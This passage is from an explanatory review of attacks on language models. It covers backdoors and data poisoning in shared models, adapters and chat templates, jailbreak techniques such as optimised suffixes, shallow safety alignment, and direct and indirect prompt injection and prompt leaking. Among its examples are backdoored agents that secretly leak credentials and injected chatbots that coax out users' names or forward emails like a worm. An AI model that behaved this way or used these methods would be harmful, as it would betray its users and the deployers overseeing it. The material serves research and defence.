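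This is suggestive, but the comparison changes more than one thing. Both kinds of classifier had all their weights retrained, and the paper does not measure the weights to test its intuition that prompt-based training "will not change the language model much". The searches also differed. A conventional classifier has no blank to fill, so the researchers looked for strings that disturbed the vector it uses to summarise the text, and that search may have been weaker.

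Another explanation fits the results about as well: reusing the base model's word predictions may matter more than the amount of retraining. A prompt-adapted model still answers through those predictions, which the triggers were selected to disrupt. A conventional classifier replaces that step with a new output layer. Testing the same triggers on both kinds of classifier would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

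The BERT results are also hard to explain by closeness to one base model, since BERT does not share RoBERTa's weights. Many of the triggers resemble scraps of web pages, such as button labels and bits of code, which Xu and colleagues attribute to badly cleaned training text. Different models could learn similar associations from similar text. But Xu and colleagues give no random-word baseline for BERT, so some of the 41 per cent may reflect a general sensitivity to added words.

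Conventional classifiers are still vulnerable to triggers, since the 2019 searches found them by working on such classifiers directly. Xu and colleagues' result is about whether an attacker can find triggers using the base model alone, without searching on the classifier itself.

### What carries over to instruction-tuned models

The success rates don't apply to current models. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, predicted one of a few label words and was given a few dozen examples of its task. Current models write whole replies, so changing one predicted word has much less effect.

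The inheritance argument, however, is stronger for prompt-based deployment than it was in 2022. A developer who only writes a system prompt changes no weights, so the model keeps all its weaknesses, and the prompt only affects how easily an attacker can reach them. Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models in *One Leak Away* and found that jailbreaks made on an open chat model transferred better to models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks made on unrelated models did. Those fine-tuned models still answer by writing text, as their base did, which fits the idea that inheritance depends on keeping the base model's way of answering.

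### Planted triggers and the supply chain

A backdoor trigger works only if someone alters the model before the deployer receives it, whereas a found trigger works on the unaltered model. The attacker can choose the backdoor's trigger string and make it very reliable. The string must also appear in the product's input later, which is easy to arrange if the product reads email from strangers.

Xu and colleagues thought planted triggers had limited use because the victim must download a tampered model, but downloading models from strangers is now routine. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format for compressed models, on the sharing site Hugging Face in April 2026. Model makers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers produce most of the compressed copies that people run.

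The tampering can start much earlier, with text on the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker therefore needs a roughly constant number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the dataset as was usually assumed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in a more harmful attack, in which the group fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

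Attackers can also plant triggers in adapters, which are small files of weight changes that specialise a base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users download adapters without any institutional review. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained an adapter to detect prompt injection and added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones. The adapter still classified about 95 per cent of ordinary test prompts correctly, but it let through every injection that contained the trigger. Normal testing would not have alerted a developer who installed it as a safeguard. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter version needed fewer poisoned examples.

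Someone who republishes a whole model can edit its weights directly. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002 per cent of the parameters of Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and got a chosen short output in under six minutes. The edited model's most likely next token matched the original's on all eight reference prompts. Eight prompts are far too few to show that nothing else changed, but they do show that a quick check could miss the backdoor. A checksum would not help if the publisher planted the backdoor, because it confirms only that a file is the one the publisher listed.

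An attacker can even add a trigger without changing the model's weights. GGUF files carry their own chat template, which is a small program, and Fogel and colleagues added a condition to it that inserts hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent on average when the phrase was present, and did not change measurably when it was absent. Strictly speaking, the model has no backdoor, since it is following an instruction in a privileged position, but the deployer faces much the same problem. The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automated scans.

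Criminals have started to use this method. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), three gave coding agents instructions to download and run a script whenever the user typed a common opening to a question. The other two hid a Windows trojan in the model file, and a template update on 26 November made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack it. "Victims" is too strong a word, because these two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies downloaded before the update contained nothing to launch the trojan. Five models in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but the scan covered malicious files and templates and could not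 rule out triggers trained into the weights.

An agent's trigger can be a condition such as the date, as well as text that an attacker sends. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment in which agents behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, they added a tool call that leaked credentials in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, without mentioning it in the visible reply. Monitoring the agents' tool calls detected the added calls.

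Checking the weights before deployment is harder. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them and to react to partial versions of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, and that it needs the model's files, so developers who rent a model through an API can't use it. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five tampered models as backdoored but gave the fifth the same "suspicious" verdict as all 17 clean ones, so a deployer could use it to reject some bad models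 but not to confirm that a model is clean.

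## Jailbreaks and why they work

Most of the triggers described so far make a model get a task wrong. A jailbreak instead gets a model to carry out a task that it can do but that its maker trained it to refuse. It targets the model's safety training, whatever product the model runs in.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines "restricted behaviour" as anything that a model's safety training teaches it to avoid. A jailbreak attack replaces a prompt P that asks for restricted behaviour with a modified prompt P′. It succeeds if the model answers P′ with an on-topic response to P. The response doesn't have to be accurate, so a success rate under this definition measures how often refusals fail rather than how much an attacker gains.

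OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, describing jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around refusal training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses a broader one that covers any technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, including the separate classifiers that block requests before the model answers. An attack that gets around refusal training can still be blocked by a classifier, so the two definitions can give very different success rates.

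A model with no system prompt can still be jailbroken, because its refusals come from its weights. Wei and colleagues used a one-sentence system prompt to tell GPT-4 to be helpful. The prompt contained no safety rule, so their attacks must have overridden the model's training.

Breaking a harmless rule usually isn't a jailbreak. If a user talks the email assistant into a four-sentence summary when the developer's limit is three, the user has overridden the developer's instruction but not the model's safety training. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is similar. Anthropic leaves such leaks out of its draft severity scale for jailbreaks and publishes its own system prompts anyway. A jailbreak doesn't have to elicit harmful behaviour, though. Wei and colleagues count a model inventing personal details about itself as restricted behaviour, since training discourages that too.

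Bypasses of mistaken refusals are harder to classify. If a model refuses an innocent question because of an alarming word, and its maker wanted such questions answered, a user who rewords the question is only working around an error. But makers also block some harmless requests on purpose. In June 2026, Amazon researchers prompted Claude Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for almost three weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things. It had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably benign requests as a "safety margin", and it judged that the bypass had unlocked only requests within that margin.

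Anthropic has an obvious interest in that verdict, but it still calls the bypass a minor jailbreak. That seems right on its broad definition, because the system did something its makers had set it to refuse. The jailbreak is just less severe because the task was harmless. Anthropic's draft scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the others. A technique that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would therefore have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

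### Four families

In a role-play prompt, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character who would not refuse. Attackers can also disguise a request without changing its meaning, for example by encoding it, translating it or splitting up its sensitive words. In a long conversation, the attacker can approach the request gradually and adjust after each reply. An optimised suffix is a string, found by automatic search, that the attacker adds to the end of a request. It usually looks like gibberish, whereas people can read the other kinds of jailbreak and come up with them on their own. Attackers often combine several kinds.

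### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid restricted behaviour, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third.

A developer might train a model never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A user then asks it for a radio script in which the presenter's first line promises to name the murderer. Writing that line is harmless, and instruction training makes the model more likely to do it. Once the line is written, ordinary language modelling makes a name more likely to follow, because people who promise an answer in a script usually give it, and only the safety training makes the model more likely to stop.

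The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it never learned to refuse. If the detective-novel model learned Morse code from the web but all its refusal examples were in English, a user might get the murderer's name by asking in Morse code.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues changed one element of an attack at a time. One attack on GPT-4 asked the model to begin its reply by agreeing, and it stopped working when they asked for a plain greeting instead. Another listed rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. When they reversed the rules, the model produced no restricted behaviour on any prompt in the set. In attacks that used encoding, encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded reply, but doing both worked best by far.

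They then attacked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful prompts drawn from the two companies' own adversarial testing, and with 317 more that both models refused when asked directly. At least one of the new attacks succeeded on each of the 32 prompts, and on more than 96 per cent of the prompts overall. The companies had used the 32 prompts to inform their safety training, so the models should have been especially good at refusing them.

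This is good evidence that the two ideas help people find jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they are the right explanation, because the categories are loose enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. Encoded replies, for instance, fit both. The encoding falls outside the safety training, but it may also hide the start of the answer from whatever would have triggered a refusal. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the account a hypothesis and says the specific reasons safeguards fail are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second idea to combinations, proposing that a model may resist two techniques separately but fail when they are used together, because its training never covered the pair.

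Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models larger would not solve the problem. Scale doesn't resolve the conflict between objectives, and it may widen the gap between the requests a model can interpret and those it has learned to refuse. Newer models resist jailbreaks much better, but their developers have also put far more work into safety training, so the improvement doesn't test the prediction about scale.

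### The universal trigger returns

The attacks in *Jailbroken* took human ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work by reviving the universal trigger of 2019, this time against models with refusal training. They searched for one suffix that would make several models agree to many different harmful requests:

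best suffix = the s that minimises Σ −log P(agreeing opening for x | x, s), summed over requests x and over models

As before, the loss falls as the chosen output becomes more likely.

The main difference from the 2019 work is the target of the search. Wallace and colleagues pushed every input towards the same label when attacking classifiers, and raised the probability of complete racist statements when attacking GPT-2. Zou and colleagues targeted only the start of the reply, using a different opening for each request that agreed to it and restated it. The restatement is necessary because a suffix could also make a generic agreement more likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke, which would produce nothing harmful.

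The search leaves the rest of the answer to the model. By the product rule for token probabilities,

P(harmful answer | x, s) = P(agreeing opening | x, s) × P(rest of answer | x, s, opening)

The suffix is optimised only to make the model more likely to start by agreeing, so the attack depends on the model already being likely to comply once it has started that way. Zou and colleagues describe an agreeing start as switching the model into a kind of "mode" in which it continues with the answer.

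The search for the suffix used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, much as the 2019 search did, but it compared replacements at every position at once instead of one position at a time. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84 of 100 to Llama-2-7B-Chat. A suffix found with the older AutoPrompt search succeeded on 35 of 100 on Llama 2.

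They also tried suffixes made on open models against commercial ones. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix made on Vicuna models | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
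| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The most quoted figures come from the last row, which gives the attacker up to four tries per request. The PaLM 2 column also allows eight sampled replies for each try. No single suffix worked on as many as half of the requests for any of these models, except an unusually long one, made by joining three others, that worked on 79.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. All five models are long obsolete, so the figures now matter mainly as the first strong evidence that such suffixes could transfer to commercial products.

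Suffixes transferred better to some models than to others. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs, so similarity between the models may partly explain the transfer. They also found that transfer rose during the first half of the search and then fell as the suffix became too specialised to the models it was optimised on.

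### How far suffixes transfer

Meade and colleagues, who argue in their title that such triggers are not universal, repeated the search with the same combinations of open models and tested the resulting suffixes on a wider range of targets. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the suffixes produced no average increase in the share of harmful replies, even for the requests used in the search. Suffixes made directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a well-defended model, raised its share of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes made on both sizes of Llama 2 together, two produced no harmful replies from either model.

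This is hard to reconcile with 84 successes out of 100 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, though the experiments were not identical. Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of requests and a classifier to judge the replies, whereas the earlier work matched strings of text. Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of judge can greatly change a success rate, so it may explain part of the gap. Luck probably explains some of it too, since different runs of the same search produced very different suffixes.

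The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little to GPT-4, and said their results did not contradict the earlier ones. They objected that the method doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, but did not claim that such suffixes are impossible. A later version of their paper has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

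They also found that the resistant models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Models that had only imitated examples of good replies were much easier to attack, even though some refused almost every harmful request when asked plainly. Preference optimisation may not explain the whole difference, because Llama 2 and Gemma, which were among the resistant models, also came from large companies with more resources for safety work. Still, a model's refusals of plain requests are a poor guide to its resistance to attack.

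### What a suffix does inside the model

Even on a single model, some suffixes work on many more requests than others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to find out why. They optimised each suffix on one request and then tested it on 741. Most worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the best worked on between 20 and 60 per cent.

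The explanation centres on the few chat-template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens. Like all tokens, they receive information from earlier text through attention, the part of the model that passes information between positions.

Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the attention from the suffix to these template tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and nearly every attack failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text stopped the attack only occasionally. They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then worked. Because these are interventions, they support the causal claim that the suffix's effect on those few tokens is necessary for the jailbreak and usually sufficient.

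To measure the effect, they computed a dominance score for each part of the prompt. At the last template token, the attention output is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token. The score is the fraction of that total that comes from one part of the prompt, measured in the direction of the total:

dominance of part A = (sum of A's vectors · total) / (total · total)

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (0, 1), so the total is (3, 4). The suffix's score is (3 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.84, and the request's is 4 / 25 = 0.16. The scores for all the parts add up to 1.

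The optimised suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as any other kind of added text the researchers tried, including a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers they accounted for almost all of the attention output, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing. More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation in the model's twentieth layer was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. The relationship also held among attempts the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of the jailbreak succeeding. The researchers found similar results in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

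A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, and many dominant suffixes were not very universal, but the finding suggests a simple reason why one string can work on many requests. If the tokens that decide how the answer begins contain little information about the request, then the request has less effect on how the answer begins. The model can still answer the particular question, presumably because later words in the answer can draw on the request directly.

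Ben-Tov and colleagues turned this into a defence. While the model runs, the defence finds the strongest 1 per cent of attention links from the user's text to the final template tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. It was tested on a set of attacks selected to succeed about 60 per cent of the time without it. Their success rate fell to 9 per cent on Gemma 2, 16 per cent on Qwen 2.5 and 24 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 2 percentage points at most. The attack suffixes were created before the defence, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. Only someone who runs the model and can change its internal calculations can use the defence.

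### Safety training and the first few tokens

Zou and colleagues' attack relied on the model continuing on its own after an opening that agreed to the request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that models do this because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

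In a simple experiment, researchers tested base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its reply with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. For Gemma 7B, the same few words cut the rate from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can look successful just by making the first words of a refusal likely. The safety-trained version of Llama 2 began its replies with one of two stock phrases in 96.1 per cent of cases.

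Qi and colleagues also compared the trained and base models token by token along the same harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of predictions differ:

D = Σ P_trained(w) × log [ P_trained(w) / P_base(w) ], over every possible next token w

The divergence between the trained model and the base model is zero if they make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so a trained model that got past the opening would continue much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the trained models' share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the number of supplied tokens increased.

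Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example replies don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. When training instead rewards or penalises a model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it can't learn to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a reason that applies even if the model trains on complete refusals. After the first few words, the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens. The paper also argues that an answer can become harmful partway through, so protecting only the opening isn't enough.

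This makes the idea of competing objectives more exact. The model tends to continue a reply consistently with its opening, which helps safety when the reply opens with a refusal and undermines it when the reply opens with agreement. This also helps explain why the template tokens matter so much, since they come just before the words that safety training changed most. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's assessment of harm is clearest at these tokens. When the researchers inserted them again partway through a harmful answer, a simple classifier could read the assessment from the model's internal state much more easily than from the words of the answer.

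However, shallow training can't be the whole explanation for optimised suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated their blocking experiment with an agreeing opening already written into the reply. Blocking the suffix still made most of the attacks fail, so the suffix must do more than get the model past the opening. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and doesn't establish that safety as a whole is an added filter.

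Deeper training has helped so far, as we would expect if shallow training is part of the problem. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. Its staged method raised the average from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models, which also became harder to attack by supplying the start of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment instead of the first words of a refusal. But overwriting the decision could still make the reply more or less safe, so an attacker would still want to influence it.

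### How current models fare

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported large improvements. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The comparison may overstate the improvement. OpenAI created the fixed set of jailbreaks in Astra's system card using attacker models instructed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse. To check that Astra had not learned to resist only the attackers used in training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several turns, in a test where one unsafe reply in any of n attempts counts as a failure. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that surround the model in production.

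Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4 per cent of attempts to get offensive hacking tasks past Fable 5, compared with 56.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the system blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

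Outside testers also found that the models had improved but could still be jailbroken. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (*One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*). The suspension in June cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is probably too low. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concluded that overall averages understate their remaining weakness.

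The differences between companies are larger than these averages suggest. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

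Experts with enough time have generally managed to jailbreak language models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations (the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). In 2026, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

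Protection also varies by subject because companies have concentrated on a few dangerous areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that a model can look very robust in its system card while people on social media quickly get toxic text out of it. Stronger protection in the priority areas also inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1, but its classifiers still block some harmless requests. The company considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

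## Prompt injection in deployed applications

Prompt injection gets past the instructions that a developer or user gives a model, whereas a jailbreak gets past the training its maker gave it. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to print a joke phrase instead, and the model followed it. Adding a warning that the text might contain such tricks did not prevent this. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the technique a day later.

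Willison, a software developer, regarded prompt injection as a security flaw because companies were already building products that joined a customer's text onto a fixed prompt. Three days later, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. The security company Preamble had found the flaw earlier. It says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May 2022.

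Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, distinguished goal hijacking, which makes a model print text of the attacker's choosing instead of doing its task, from prompt leaking, which makes it print the developer's instructions. They tried simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. On the newest version of GPT-3 at the time, the best wordings hijacked the goal 58.6 per cent of the time and leaked the prompt 23.6 per cent of the time. Another wording of the leaking attack succeeded only 2.9 per cent of the time, so testing a single wording could make a product look much safer than it is.

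Perez and Ribeiro also found that goal hijacking succeeded only 13.8 per cent of the time on the smallest version of GPT-3. The rate did not rise steadily with capability, but a model that follows instructions better may well follow an attacker's better too. Willison (2024) described a later test that also suggests this. Researchers hid a simple question, such as which river runs through London, in text that the model was supposed to process as data. A model failed if its reply contained the answer. Every model did very poorly, and stronger ones such as GPT-4 could do worse, presumably because they were more likely to detect the question.

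### When the attacker is not the user

Perez and Ribeiro assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, put the attacker's instructions in material that a model retrieves or receives, such as web pages and emails, and called this indirect prompt injection. A direct injection, which the attacker types as a user, usually affects only the attacker's own session. An indirect injection takes effect in somebody else's session, where the model may have access to that person's mail and files.

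The team built a mock assistant with tools for searching, email, an address book and memory. It also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search chatbot, through a browser sidebar that let the chatbot read the page on screen. Instructions on the page that were invisible to a human reader changed the chatbot's behaviour, often for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a page.

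Injected instructions did not have to be detailed to work. In one test, the researchers instructed Bing Chat to persuade the user to reveal their name without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. The chatbot asked about the user's plans and job, then whether the user wrote under a real name. On the mock assistant, an email containing an injection made the model forward the email to everyone in the address book, so the injection could spread like a computer worm. Another injection made the model save part of the attack to its memory, and the attack resumed in a later session when the user asked the model to read its notes.

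These demonstrations show what could happen but not how often. The researchers prepared the content that the mock tools returned, and the paper gives no success rates for these attacks. Their injections into a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs. The main result is that anyone who could place text where a model would read it could cause many of the harms that previously required breaking into a computer.

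Direct and indirect injection can be hard to tell apart. Greshake and colleagues mention attackers who trick users into pasting prepared text into a chatbot, so that the user submits text the attacker wrote. Likewise, the simple summariser described earlier puts the landlord's email in the same message as the user's question. Classifying such cases by who wrote the instructions is more useful than classifying them by who submitted them, because the user has no wish to attack anyone and may not know that the instructions are there.

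### What an injection overrides

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), define prompt injection by its effect on a trusted instruction. A model receives a system prompt, a user's message and various data. An attacker adds text to the message or the data so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority, and the reply then violates the developer's rules or the user's intent. The attacker's problem resembles the earlier searches for triggers:

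best injection = the x that maximises P(reply meets the attacker's goal | system prompt, user's message and data, with x added)

The attacker controls only x. Damianakis and Psounis assume the attacker knows roughly what kind of product the target is but not its exact system prompt. The payload is the part of x that states what the attacker wants, and the rest of x is there to make the model act on the payload.

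This definition needs some account of which instructions a model should trust. Damianakis and Psounis combined several vendors' documents into one order of authority:

| Authority | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's fixed rules and safety training |
| Full | The system prompt of the company providing the platform |
| High | The developer's prompt and most descriptions of tools |
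| Medium | The user's messages and personal settings |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Tool output, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and text quoted in a user's message |

Text from a lower row should not override text from a higher one, however authoritative it sounds, unless someone higher up has delegated authority to it. Developers train models to follow this order, but training only makes compliance more likely.

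The table is a summary, not an industry standard. For example, vendors differ in where they rank a model's own earlier replies. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, treats tool descriptions as untrusted by default because a stranger may have written them.

### The boundary with jailbreaks

Many writers use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Greshake and colleagues count getting around content restrictions as prompt injection, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT among their examples of prompt injection. Willison (2024) objected to this usage. His definition of prompt injection, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaks instead attack the safety filters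 built into the model.

Damianakis and Psounis make nearly the same distinction. They define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and a prompt injection by its method, overriding an instruction from the developer or user.

Suppose a customer gets a shop's support bot to print its confidential system prompt. This is an injection, since the customer has overridden the developer's instructions and the prompt may contain nothing that safety training covers. The case for calling it an injection is weaker if the developer never asked for secrecy and the bot answers a question about its instructions, because it's hard to say which instruction the customer has overridden.

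Suppose a piece of text makes a shop's bot recommend a rival shop. The text is a prompt injection, and refusal training is unlikely to help because recommending a shop is harmless in itself. If the customer typed the text, the injection is direct and mainly embarrasses the developer. A rival could instead put the text in a product review that the bot reads. The injection would then be indirect, and the bot might send many other customers elsewhere.

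If a user disguises a harmful request so that a model with no system prompt complies, the attack is a jailbreak. It can't be a prompt injection, because the request comes from the user and there are no developer instructions to override.

A text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, but the distinction matters for testing. Damianakis and Psounis found that 20 of the 24 attack templates they took from one agent-safety benchmark were jailbreaks, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence of resistance to injection.

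### Leaked system prompts in practice

Prompt leaking remains easy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They sent each application a set of published attacks, repeating each attack ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89 per cent) leaked their prompts. The lowest rate on any platform was 81 per cent.

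These are rates per application after many tries, so a single attempt would succeed less often. A model can also generate a plausible but false system prompt, so the researchers asked the developers they could reach to confirm leaks. For the other cases, they required consistent content in at least seven of ten replies and agreement between two reviewers. A model could still generate the same false prompt repeatedly, but this is unlikely to explain most of the cases.

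In about 52 per cent of the leaking applications, the prompt included an instruction to keep it secret. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. They don't guarantee secrecy, but estimating how much they help also requires knowing what share of the applications that did not leak had them. If nearly all of those applications did, the instructions would look fairly useful.

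Most leaks exposed only how the application worked, which a competitor could copy, but some did more damage. Of the leaking applications, 4.7 per cent revealed material from private documents, 2.9 per cent personal details of the developer and 1.6 per cent secrets such as access keys. A travel planner's prompt, for instance, contained the key to a paid mapping service. Developers can avoid leaking keys this way by keeping them out of prompts.

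### Six ways to subvert a model

Damianakis and Psounis also built PIAtlas, a taxonomy of injections. They hold the payload fixed and ask what else an attacker can change to make a model act on it. In their simplified picture, a model reads text, attributes it to a source, and decides whether it is an instruction and what priority it has. The model then weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in context and chooses how to respond. An attacker can interfere with each of these six decisions.

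The table shows what percentage of the attack templates in each of two collections used each method. One collection has 4,663 templates from thirteen published benchmarks. The other is a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt their attacks to its defences. A template can use several methods, so the columns add up to more than 100.

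| What the attacker changes | Why it can work | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
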